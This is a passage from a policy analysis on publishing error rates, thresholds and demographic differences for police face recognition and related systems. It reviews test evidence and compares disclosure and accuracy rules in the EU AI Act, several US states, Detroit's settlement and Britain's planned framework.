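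Police chiefs accept part of this criticism. According to the Major Cities Chiefs Association, NIST's database searches do not include the lowest-quality pictures. The test with webcam images is probably the closest match to police work, so police must estimate how the results would apply to their own pictures.

The difference could be large. Brookings reports that the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.1 per cent of searches with high-quality pictures, but error rates reached 20 per cent with poorer ones. Even the 0.1 per cent may be too low for an agency that uses a threshold. NIST's measure counts a search as a success if the right person ranks first, however low the score, but a threshold could remove that person from the results.

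In a 2024 article setting out the ACLU's objections, data scientist Marissa Gerchick and lawyer Matt Cagle argue that no laboratory test can reproduce police use, partly because laboratories do not have each community's database or the full range of bad pictures that officers submit. This is true, but a test can be useful without matching every search. An agency could take old cases in which it is certain who was in the picture and have its own operators repeat the searches without knowing the answer. It would also need cases in which the person was not in the database.

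Solved cases probably have better pictures than unsolved ones, so the agency could add pictures of volunteers taken by the same street and shop cameras. The police chiefs already advise agencies to keep typical probe images and a typical database for retesting products. Peterson and colleagues found that very few agencies formally test accuracy themselves.

Police in a large city can already count how many face search requests are suitable and how many produce a potential lead. The Major Cities Chiefs Association published 2020 figures for one large American city, which it did not name. The city's police received more than 1,000 requests for face searches. Trained examiners judged 49.8 per cent of the requests suitable, and 71.7 per cent of the suitable ones produced a potential lead, or 35.7 per cent of all requests.

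These figures don't measure accuracy, because a potential lead may be wrong. The department also reported that it knew of nobody wrongly accused because of face recognition, but it might not hear about every mistake. The figures do show that local practice affects which test is relevant. Examiners rejected half the requests, so a test on every picture officers submitted would make the system look less accurate than it was in use, while a test on passport-style portraits would probably make it look more accurate.

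Vendors generally do not have figures that are valid for police use, but they could produce them with agencies and an independent tester. This changes who should have to publish. A vendor can report how a particular version of its system performs in a standard test, while the agency has to supply the settings, operators and typical pictures.

### Results by picture quality and demographic group

A single error rate can hide large differences. Gerchick and Cagle cite an NEC algorithm that found the right person in more than 98 per cent of searches in some NIST tests. In other NIST tests, its false positive rate for Black men was more than three times that for white men at various thresholds. They add that a search can count as a success if the right person appears anywhere on the candidate list. A system with a 98 per cent success rate could therefore return 199 wrong people with every correct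 match if each list has 200 candidates.

Vendors read the same tests more favourably. In a paper on NIST's data, SIA (2020) stressed that differences between groups were "undetectable" in the most accurate algorithms. Both readings can be correct, because products differ widely. A buyer therefore needs the figures for the particular product, at the threshold the buyer plans to use, rather than an average for the best products.

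What counts as "undetectable" also depends on the size of the test. Showing that an error rate is below 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, takes about 300 searches without an error. A tester who wanted to show this for six demographic groups at three levels of picture quality would have 18 combinations to test and would need about 5,400 searches, or more if any search produced an error.

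That number is manageable for a national laboratory but large for a small police department. The National Academies recommend national standards with several levels of strictness. Each level would define the minimum picture quality and the acceptable error rates and differences between groups, and regulators would choose the level that suited the use. The National Academies also call for a way to measure false positives in CCTV pictures, which they connect to the wrongful arrests of several Black people. A department could then use national results for pictures like its own and run a smaller test to check that those results apply locally.

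### Products tuned to the test

A public ranking gives vendors a reason to do well on the test, whether or not their products improve. A vendor could submit a special version that suits the test pictures or is too slow to use with a large database. The Major Cities Chiefs Association warns about both and says the tested algorithm should match the one police buy.

A law could require the vendor to name the exact product version in the sales contract and have later versions tested again. Testers could also change the pictures regularly and keep them secret until after the test. Neither measure would stop a vendor from concentrating on clear portraits if those were all the laboratory used. The best remedy for that is to add pictures from police work, so that tuning the product to the test also makes it more accurate in police use.

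### Probabilities and recorded outcomes

For the reasons given earlier, nobody can provide a calibrated probability valid for every police search. An agency could estimate how often its own reported matches are right, but it would need to know what happened after each search. The Major Cities Chiefs Association acknowledges that learning this is difficult. Examiners often work separately from investigators to limit bias, so they may never learn how the case ended. An investigator may also drop a lead for reasons unrelated to whether it was right.

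The National Academies want police forces that receive federal grants to publish regular statistics on arrests that involved a face recognition match, including the number of false positives, and to report every arrest that turned out to be wrong. These statistics would help the public judge the system as a whole, but they would leave out most of the wrong leads that police dropped before an arrest. An officer who used the share of correct arrests to estimate the chance that a new lead was right would therefore probably overestimate it.

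### Which decisions would improve

Published figures probably help buyers most. A police department choosing between two products needs to know which makes fewer mistakes in the same test, and it can learn this even if neither error rate applies exactly to its own searches. Brookings treats this comparison as a main purpose of compulsory testing, and argues that a fair comparison requires a standard method and an independent tester. The ranking could still mislead buyers if one product was better with clear portraits and the other with blurred video frames.

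Tests also help buyers check advertising claims. POGO quotes Clearview AI's claim that "you will almost never get a false positive". In a 2019 paper, SIA, a trade association whose members later included Clearview, wrote that false positives are inevitable when police search for an unknown person. A buyer who reads both statements still does not know how often false positives occur. A published rate, with the threshold and database size, would show this.

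The benefit to officers is less certain. One person interviewed by Peterson and colleagues warned that a high advertised accuracy can make analysts too confident. For example, according to the National Academies, the best algorithms return the right entry from a government database of 12 million people in 99.9 per cent of searches when the picture is clear enough. An officer could easily take this to mean that 99.9 per cent of matches are right, but the figure does not cover searches for people who are not in the database.

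The objection that scores give false precision is also strongest here, because an officer may read a score as a probability. In the experiments described earlier, scores helped some people judge single pairs of faces but did not clearly help people who searched candidate lists. Telling participants a system's accuracy made no significant difference.

The National Academies recommended that a federal working group decide whether officers should get "additional information about confidence levels" or an unranked list of everyone above a minimum score. An unranked list would have the same drawback as the shuffled lists discussed earlier, but the agency could still keep the scores in the record for supervisors and the defence.

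Judges and defence lawyers have more time than officers to study the figures, and experts can explain them. CDT argues that police will be more careful if they know that a judge may exclude evidence from a badly conducted search. This seems plausible, but it depends on officers disclosing the search. Defendants cannot use a published error rate if they do not know that police used face recognition.

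So the third premise is strong for error rates used by buyers, auditors and courts, but weaker for scores used by officers. A threshold mainly helps people who can compare it with test results. A calibrated probability could help everyone, but an inaccurate one would be worse than none because people would have good reason to trust it.

### Trade secrets

Vendors may object that publication would reveal trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to publishing source code, but a weak one to publishing error rates, even those that may hurt sales, because error rates measure how well a product works without revealing how it works.

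The same is true of most of what CDT wants defendants to receive, such as the threshold, the other candidates and the quality of the picture. These describe how police ran a search. But the other candidates have a right to privacy, so a court might limit who can see their names and photographs.

The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents police chiefs, would go further than publishing error rates. It says vendors should disclose where they got the pictures they used to train their algorithms and what legal right they had to use them. Some vendors may consider this information commercially sensitive, and buyers can learn the error rates without it.

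Vendors could give the most sensitive material to independent auditors instead of publishing it. SIA lists third-party audits of a system's design, settings and performance as one way to hold users accountable, and the National Academies recommend periodic independent audits of the software and its users' skills. But auditors can only examine what they receive, and in Britain the data protection regulator learned of the national algorithm's bias more than a year after police chiefs did. Auditing also does not replace disclosure to defendants, who need to challenge the search in their own case.

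### Help for people avoiding recognition

Another objection is that published weaknesses would help suspects avoid detection. For retrospective face searches, this risk seems small. A robber who reads that the threshold is 0.80 cannot tell what score an image from a shop's camera will get, and robbers already know that a mask makes recognition harder. London's police publish their live recognition thresholds after deployments, which suggests that they consider the risk acceptable.

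Publishing test results is riskier for weapon scanners. If a test showed that a scanner usually missed a particular kind of knife carried in a particular position, publishing those details could help an attacker. The vendor could publish the overall miss rate and false alarm rate, and give the details only to buyers and auditors. But the overall miss rate should include the tests with that knife, or a school could buy the scanner without knowing about an important weakness.

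### Fewer leads for police

Publication might also pressure police to raise their thresholds, which would make them miss some correct leads. British forces complained of losing leads when the national threshold rose, and police chiefs soon reversed the change. According to POGO, Amazon promoted the fact that police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more ...".

Publishing a threshold lets people see the trade-off between finding the right person and returning a stranger, without requiring anyone to change the threshold. In the British laboratory results described earlier, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 found the right person in another 0.5 per cent of searches for people in the database, but returned a stranger in another 10.4 per cent of searches for people who were not in it. If one search in five is for someone in the database, then over 1,000 searches the lower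 threshold would give one more correct match and return a stranger in about 83 more searches.

A force might accept a particular error rate in a murder investigation if trained reviewers checked every candidate, but the same rate would be much harder to justify for shoplifting. Without published figures, people outside the force cannot discuss whether its choice is reasonable.

Unlike a publication requirement, a compulsory minimum threshold could directly reduce the number of leads. The National Academies want police forces with federal grants to use systems that return no candidates if none reaches a minimum score. The people Peterson and colleagues interviewed disagreed about thresholds. Some thought a search didn't need one if a person reviewed a ranked list, while others would use the vendor's default or choose a setting based on the expected number of false positives. A lawmaker could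 require publication without settling that dispute.

### Money and flexibility

Good tests cost money, and rules can become outdated. SIA argues that no single law could deal adequately with every use of face recognition. This is a sound objection to setting one threshold or one required error rate for every product. It is a weaker objection to requiring vendors to report each product's version, test conditions and results, because the reported figures would change as the technology did.

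Public spending on these systems is already large. Federal auditors, cited by Kinsey, found that the Department of Homeland Security committed more than $70 million to three face recognition systems in the 2020 fiscal year. A shared national test would probably cost each police department much less than a test of its own, but small vendors would need a low fee or public support to take part.

Nobody can calculate how many wrongful arrests publication would prevent because, as the National Academies also found, the United States has no comprehensive data on such arrests. Kinsey argues that governments should not pay for recognition technology if they cannot estimate its benefits. By the same standard, supporters of compulsory publication should have to show that it works. They could start with inexpensive requirements, such as publishing existing test results, and see whether buyers and courts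 use the results before asking for more.

### The danger of official approval

Gerchick and Cagle of the ACLU argue that a required accuracy score would make policymakers think they had solved the problem, when face recognition would be dangerous even if it never made a mistake. A perfectly accurate system could let a government follow people to a protest or a doctor's office. Gerchick and Cagle also say that vendors routinely use good test results to sell their products to government agencies.

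The argument is strongest against laws that set a pass mark. A draft from a subcommittee of NAIAC, a federal advisory committee on AI, recommended that police buy software only if the vendor can demonstrate high accuracy in NIST's tests. Such a rule would exclude bad products, but a police department could also present a pass as evidence that its own use of the software was safe.

Choosing a meaningful pass mark is also hard. Brookings suggests borrowing a rule of thumb from American employment law, so that accuracy could differ by no more than 20 per cent between demographic groups. At a threshold of 0.80, Britain's Cognitec algorithm could pass that test even though its false positive rate was roughly 250 times as high for Black women as for white subjects. In searches for people who were not in the database, it correctly returned nobody 99.96 per cent of the time for white subjects and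 90.1 per cent of the time for Black women, a difference of about 10 per cent.

Requiring vendors to publish their results without setting a pass mark would avoid some of this danger, since the law would not certify any product as safe. Vendors would still advertise their best figures, so the law could require them to give the false positive rate and the differences between groups just as prominently. Brookings concedes that taking a NIST test is a low bar but defends it as a beginning that lawmakers can build on, while the ACLU worries that lawmakers might stop there.

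Accuracy rules can also be combined with limits on use. CDT shares the ACLU's view that the technology is dangerous whether it works badly or well. It still recommends independent testing, along with a ban on scanning crowds and a rule that police may search only for someone they have probable cause to believe committed a serious crime. A system would then need a good error rate, but that alone would not make a search lawful.

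The ACLU's objection is a reason for lawmakers to separate publication from approval, but not a strong reason to keep the results secret. Gerchick and Cagle themselves use NIST's published figures to show that a product with a high overall score can perform very differently across racial groups.

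## What laws and procurement rules require

Few laws require anyone to publish error rates for a police recognition system. More often, laws set a minimum test score, limit what officers may do with a match, or require the vendor to give accuracy figures to the buyer. Most of these rules cover only face recognition.

### Accuracy figures for the buyer

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats remote biometric identification as high-risk. Most police face searches count as remote biometric identification because the person in the picture takes no active part in the search. Article 15 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the accuracy the buyer can expect, any known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, how well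 the system performs for particular groups of people.

These figures go to the police force that buys the system, not to the public. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems and requires most providers to upload their instructions to it, but providers of law enforcement systems are exempt from that requirement and register in a section closed to the public. A journalist or defence lawyer who wanted the figures would have to rely on national disclosure rules.

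The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not name the metrics a provider must use. A vendor might therefore declare how often its software finds the right person but not how often it returns a stranger. Whether regulators would accept that depends partly on technical standards, which are behind schedule.

Police will have to wait for the figures, partly because the standards are late. The accuracy duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems. It cited missing standards, the slow appointment of national regulators and the cost to industry.

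Products already on sale by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One sale is enough for a product to count as already on sale, so a vendor that sells a face search system to a single police force in November 2027 can sell identical copies to others in 2029 without declaring their accuracy under the Act. This gives vendors a reason to keep selling old versions.

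A provider that breaks the accuracy rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower, and the 2026 regulation extends this lower limit to some mid-sized companies. Each member state decides to what extent it can fine its own public authorities.

### Virginia's 98 per cent rule

Virginia sets a minimum test score for the face recognition software its police use. A 2021 law barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. Virginia General Assembly's *SB741* (2022) replaced that ban with an approval system, under which the state's purchasing division may approve only software that NIST has evaluated. The algorithm must have achieved a true positive rate of 98 per cent or more in a NIST test on at least one set of pictures "relevant to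 the application", and it must show "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups.

The rule covers local and campus police, and the Code of Virginia applies the same test to the State Police. The purchasing division of the Virginia Department of General Services put the rule into practice through its *DPS Directive* on approved algorithms. Vendors must also supply new NIST results every year. A vendor that does not meet these requirements cannot get its product approved for Virginia's police.

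The 98 per cent figure covers only true positives and sets no limit on false positives, so a low threshold can help a product reach it. The National Physical Laboratory's results for Britain's Cognitec algorithm show what could happen if a regulator applied that figure to them.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | Stranger returned, if the person is not in it | Reaches 98 per cent? |
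|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | No |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | Yes |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | Yes |

The setting that returned a stranger in a third of searches would pass, even though the one with the fewest false matches would fail. Virginia relies on NIST's tests, which make this harder to exploit because they often report true positives at a fixed false positive rate. But the law does not specify which false positive rate to use, or require police to set their threshold to match it.

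The condition on demographic groups has a similar gap, because the law does not specify which kind of performance the state must compare. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software found the right person in 98.7 per cent of searches for white subjects and 99.4 per cent for Black women, which most people would call a minimal variation. Its false positive rates for the same groups were 0.04 and 9.9 per cent, so whether the software meets the condition depends on which rates the state compares.

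A product also needs to reach 98 per cent on only one relevant set of pictures. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, discusses this test among shortcomings that could affect people of colour most. If the state accepted clear arrest photographs as relevant to searches with CCTV stills, a product could pass without anyone testing it on the kind of picture that causes police the most trouble.

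In its own report, Virginia State Police (2024) pointed readers to NIST's verification test. That test relates only loosely to police work because it compares pairs of pictures, as when a phone checks its owner's face, instead of searching a whole database.

The same report identified the algorithm in use as RankOne-014 and explained that algorithms update automatically during routine maintenance. NIST's results apply only to the version it tested, so with annual checks, police could use a new version for months before anyone confirmed that it still met the standard.

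Virginia's agencies, unlike its vendors, have to report publicly on how they use the technology. A reporting guide from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services has fields for the type of offence, the kind of database, and the subject's race, ethnicity and gender. Three outcome fields record whether the search produced a list of candidates, whether the examiner offered a lead, and whether police closed a case involving that lead. None of the three records whether the lead pointed to the wrong person, so a wrongful arrest could appear in the data only as a search that produced a lead.

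The penalties apply to operators. An operator who breaks the agency's policy or runs an unauthorised search commits a misdemeanour and must retrain before using the system again. After a second violation, the agency must dismiss the operator. These sanctions are unusually strong, but they punish misuse and would not apply to an operator who followed the rules and picked the wrong face.

Lawmakers set all of these rules to expire. The heading of the campus police provision in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval* (2022) reads "Effective until July 1, 2026". The online Code still contained the 98 per cent rule for campus police on 18 July, which suggests that lawmakers had extended it. If the rules did lapse, the stricter 2021 ban would presumably return.

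### Independent testing and public reports

Washington State's law comes closer to compulsory publication. Senate Bill 6280, passed in 2020 and effective from July 2021, requires a state or local agency to write an accountability report before it starts using face recognition. The report must name the vendor, product and version, describe the system's limitations, and give its rate of false matches. It must also explain how the agency will deal with any independently measured error rate above 1 per cent. The agency must consult the public, then post the final report online at least 90 days before using the system.

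The duty to publish falls on the agency, which knows its own settings and purpose. But the law does not define the rate of false matches, so an agency could choose a definition that makes its system look more accurate. In the British test, Cognitec's false positive identification rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 0.2 per cent overall and 1.2 per cent for Black women. An agency that reported only the overall rate would publish a figure well under 1 per cent and would not have to explain the higher rate for Black women.

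One per cent is also a much looser standard for live recognition than for retrospective searches, because it would allow about 200 false alerts in a crowd of 20,000.

Washington also requires agencies to make their vendors let independent testers measure a system's accuracy and look for unfair differences between groups. The vendor must provide an API, which lets other software send pictures to the system and receive the results, or an equivalent. If testers find material differences, the vendor has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce them. The vendor does not have to reveal proprietary data.

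API access largely resolves the trade secrets objection, since a tester can count errors without seeing the source code. It does not guarantee a test, because someone still has to pay for it and collect suitable pictures. Testing through an API also leaves out the operators who review the candidates. Washington separately requires agencies to test a system under operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, such as those affecting access to housing, jobs or criminal justice.

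Colorado adopted a similar law in 2022 that requires accountability reports, outside testing and human review. Neither state's law includes a schedule of fines like the EU's, so an agency that published a vague report would be more likely to face political criticism or a lawsuit than an automatic penalty.

### Purchasing terms

A city without such a law can ask for the same information in its contracts. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that the city of San José founded in 2023, publishes a template, the AI FactSheet, in which vendors describe their system's training and test data, performance metrics, bias, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. A police department could use it to request, for example, false positive rates on blurred pictures before signing a contract.

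The FactSheet is voluntary. It binds a vendor only if the agency makes it part of the tender or contract, and the remedy for a false answer is then whatever the contract provides. The template does not ensure that the public sees the answers. Its main advantage is that many agencies asking the same questions can compare answers and have more bargaining power than one police department.

The US federal government has purchasing rules for its own agencies, including the FBI and the immigration services. Memorandum M-24-18, which the White House budget office issued under President Biden in 2024, directed agencies buying biometric systems to consider whether vendors had collected the data lawfully and whether the data were accurate enough for reliable identification. It also directed them to look for documents or test results that supported the system's ability to match identities.

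The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which emphasises competition, American products and faster purchasing. The new memorandum has no comparable section on biometrics and relies instead on a general category of "high-impact" AI, defined in a companion memorandum, M-25-21. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them and monitor them afterwards, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

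AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. An agency that treats every face match as only a lead could argue that no match is ever the principal basis for an arrest. Under the companion memorandum, certain biometric uses are presumed to be high-impact, which limits this argument, but an agency can rebut the presumption. Asking for test results whenever the government bought a biometric system was simpler and harder to avoid.

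Neither memorandum applies to city or state police buying with their own money. Neither requires vendors to publish their results, although agencies must list many of their AI uses in public inventories.

### Disclosure to defendants

Congress has considered a much stronger right for defendants. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but Congress passed none of the three versions. The bill would stop vendors from citing trade secrets to withhold evidence from a defendant. It would require NIST to set standards for forensic software and run a testing programme covering accuracy and differences between groups. It would also give the defence access to the software used in the case.

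The bill covers software that produces or analyses evidence. If prosecutors present a line-up at trial without mentioning the face search behind it, they may argue that the search was not evidence. The bill would then help the defendant only if the court rejected that argument or another rule required the search to be disclosed.

Some states have passed narrower rules. Washington and Colorado require agencies to tell criminal defendants before trial that police used face recognition on them. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, goes further by requiring prosecutors to name the systems and databases police searched and disclose the results that led to further investigation. Those results may not include the candidates police ignored, whose scores could show how weak the match was. The New Jersey court in *Arteaga* ordered fuller disclosure, including those scores.

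### Limits on what police may do with a result

Other rules restrict arrests without regulating confidence scores or error rates. In 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongfully arrested. The city agreed that police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face search or a line-up that followed directly from one. Officers must have independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before putting that person in a line-up. The settlement also required training and an audit of earlier cases, and a federal court can enforce it for four years.

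The restriction on line-ups is the valuable part of Detroit's rule. A rule against relying "solely" on a match would probably not have prevented Robert Dillon's arrest, because police also had the restaurant manager's identification. Under Detroit's rule, the officer would have needed evidence such as a payment record before showing the manager Dillon's photograph.

Washington and Colorado forbid police to use a face match as the only basis for probable cause. Maryland requires additional, independently obtained evidence, so its rule may be stricter, depending on whether judges count a line-up built around the match as independent. The judge in Osorio's case in Kentucky reached a similar position on constitutional grounds, but only for a match with no corroboration.

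Virginia forbids officers to include a face match in a warrant application to establish probable cause. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) explains that the law does not treat a match as positive identification, so police need confirming evidence from other methods. The rule prevents a "93% match" from swaying a judge, but it may also keep the judge from learning that a search took place. If the application mentions only a witness who picked the suspect from a line-up, the witness will appear more independent than she was. It would be safer to let officers disclose the search but bar them from counting it, or any line-up based on it, towards probable cause.

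The EU's AI Act generally requires two competent people to check an identification separately before anyone acts on it. A member state can exempt police by law if it considers this disproportionate. The experiments on face matching suggest that the second check is much more useful if the second person does not know what the first decided. The Act's wording, "separately verified and confirmed", at least suggests that the checks should be independent in this way.

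Virginia has a comparable rule for licence plate readers. Since July 2025, police there have not been allowed to stop a car on the basis of an alert alone. The officer must either find independent grounds for suspicion or confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the database entry. Checking the match would reveal that the software had misread an H as an M, but not that the database entry was invalid, which was the problem with many of the Los Angeles alerts.

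### Bills that failed and who opposed them

Vendors do not always oppose these laws. Microsoft supported Washington's bill, whose sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. The ACLU of Washington opposed it and wanted a moratorium instead. Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill but vetoed the section creating a task force to study the technology, because the legislature had not funded it.

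A similar bill in California, AB 2261, also had Microsoft's support and included access for independent testers. The ACLU and other civil liberties groups campaigned against it because they feared that safeguards would make it easier for governments to adopt a technology the groups wanted to stop. The bill failed in committee in 2020.

California lawmakers tried again in 2024 with AB 1814, which would have barred police from making an arrest or search based solely on a face match. The bill passed the Assembly but not the Senate. Its opponents included Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Nijeer Parks, three men police had wrongly arrested after face searches. Police had put Williams's photograph in a line-up before arresting him, so a rule against relying only on the match would not have protected him.

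The bill's opponents were right to object to its wording, as Detroit's stricter settlement shows. It is less clear that defeating the bill helped. California was left without a statewide rule of this kind, and strengthening a weak restriction might have been easier than passing a new one. On the other hand, legislatures often consider a subject closed for several years after passing a law on it.

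Delay can also weaken disclosure duties, as it has in the EU. The July 2026 regulation kept Articles 13 and 15 for police systems but postponed the date they apply, so for at least 16 more months vendors can sell face recognition to European police without meeting them.

### The British plan

Britain has no law specifically for police face recognition. A member of the public who wanted to understand the rules would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and the local force's documents, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

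The government already requires independent bias testing of algorithms that the Home Office pays for. This requirement does not cover software that a force buys with its own money, but equality law still obliges the force to understand any bias in the technology it uses. Immigration officers have separate rules. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that these include accuracy thresholds for live deployments.

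On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. Under the plan in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), any facial recognition technology that police use "must be rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race. A new regulator will advise on standards and monitor compliance, and in extreme cases could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a system. The government will write a statutory code of practice for police in consultation with the regulator, and a separate one for businesses.

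The announcement does not specify whether anyone will have to publish the test results or the thresholds police use. Britain's national algorithm had already been tested, and police chiefs learned of its bias more than a year before the public did. A law that required only testing would not have prevented that delay.

The announcement describes the new algorithm for retrospective searches as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". In the laboratory's test of that algorithm, this was true at some thresholds but not at others. Readers need the full results to see this, because the government's summary leaves it out.

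The announcement also reports that fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests, and that police at the Notting Hill Carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders, arresting seven. It does not include the number of false alerts for either operation. Publishing arrests and false alerts together, as the Metropolitan Police already does for its deployments, would present the results more fairly.

The 2025 consultation listed 12 powers or duties that the new regulator might have. They include demanding information from police, issuing compliance notices, setting standards for scientific validity, declaring publicly that a force has broken the rules, and publishing an annual report. None would let the regulator make police or vendors publish error rates or thresholds. It could still require publication through the code, since the consultation suggested that it might decide what testing police must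 do. But the power to demand information covers law enforcement organisations and does not mention vendors, who may hold the only results for a new version of a system.

The government's full reply, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promises "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology. The reply also says that systems should be properly evaluated, based on sound science and kept under review, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). These principles are reasonable, but a police force could satisfy them with a confidential report.

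Some respondents to the consultation had wanted more. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, asked for technologies to be certified before police use them and for standards of scientific evaluation. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supported police use of facial recognition if it was lawful, proportionate and transparent, and insisted that data protection law stay central. The ICO can already fine organisations for breaking that law, but much of what it tells police is advice. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reported that in August 2026 the ICO was still urging forces to follow its recommendations on facial recognition.

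William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose role the new regulator is likely to absorb, welcomed the plan on 17 November but complained in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that it "lacks detail in a number of key areas". He asked who would judge whether each technology works, how national technical standards would emerge, which safeguards Parliament would put in the law and which it would leave to the code, and whether the regulator would have enough money and expertise. He had seen forces work in different ways at recent live deployments.

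A publication duty set out in the Act would bind every police force until Parliament changed it. Putting the duty in the code instead would make it easier to update as tests improve, but also easier for a later government to weaken, and its legal effect would depend on the Act's provisions on breaches of the code.

The government plans to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced when Webster wrote. The consultation asked whether the framework should also cover software that recognises vehicles and belongings, and Webster supports letting Parliament add technologies later. If the framework comes to cover plate readers and weapon detectors, they might also need independent tests, but testing them only for bias by age, gender and race would miss most of their known errors, such as misreading characters and flagging harmless objects as guns.

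Purchasing may be a quicker route. The government wants a new National Police Service to buy technology for all forces, and on 25 November the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine those proposals and whether police technology delivers its intended benefits. Without waiting for the bill, a single national buyer could refuse to sign a contract unless the vendor agreed to publish independent error rates for every version it supplied. Few vendors could afford to lose all 43 forces as customers at once.
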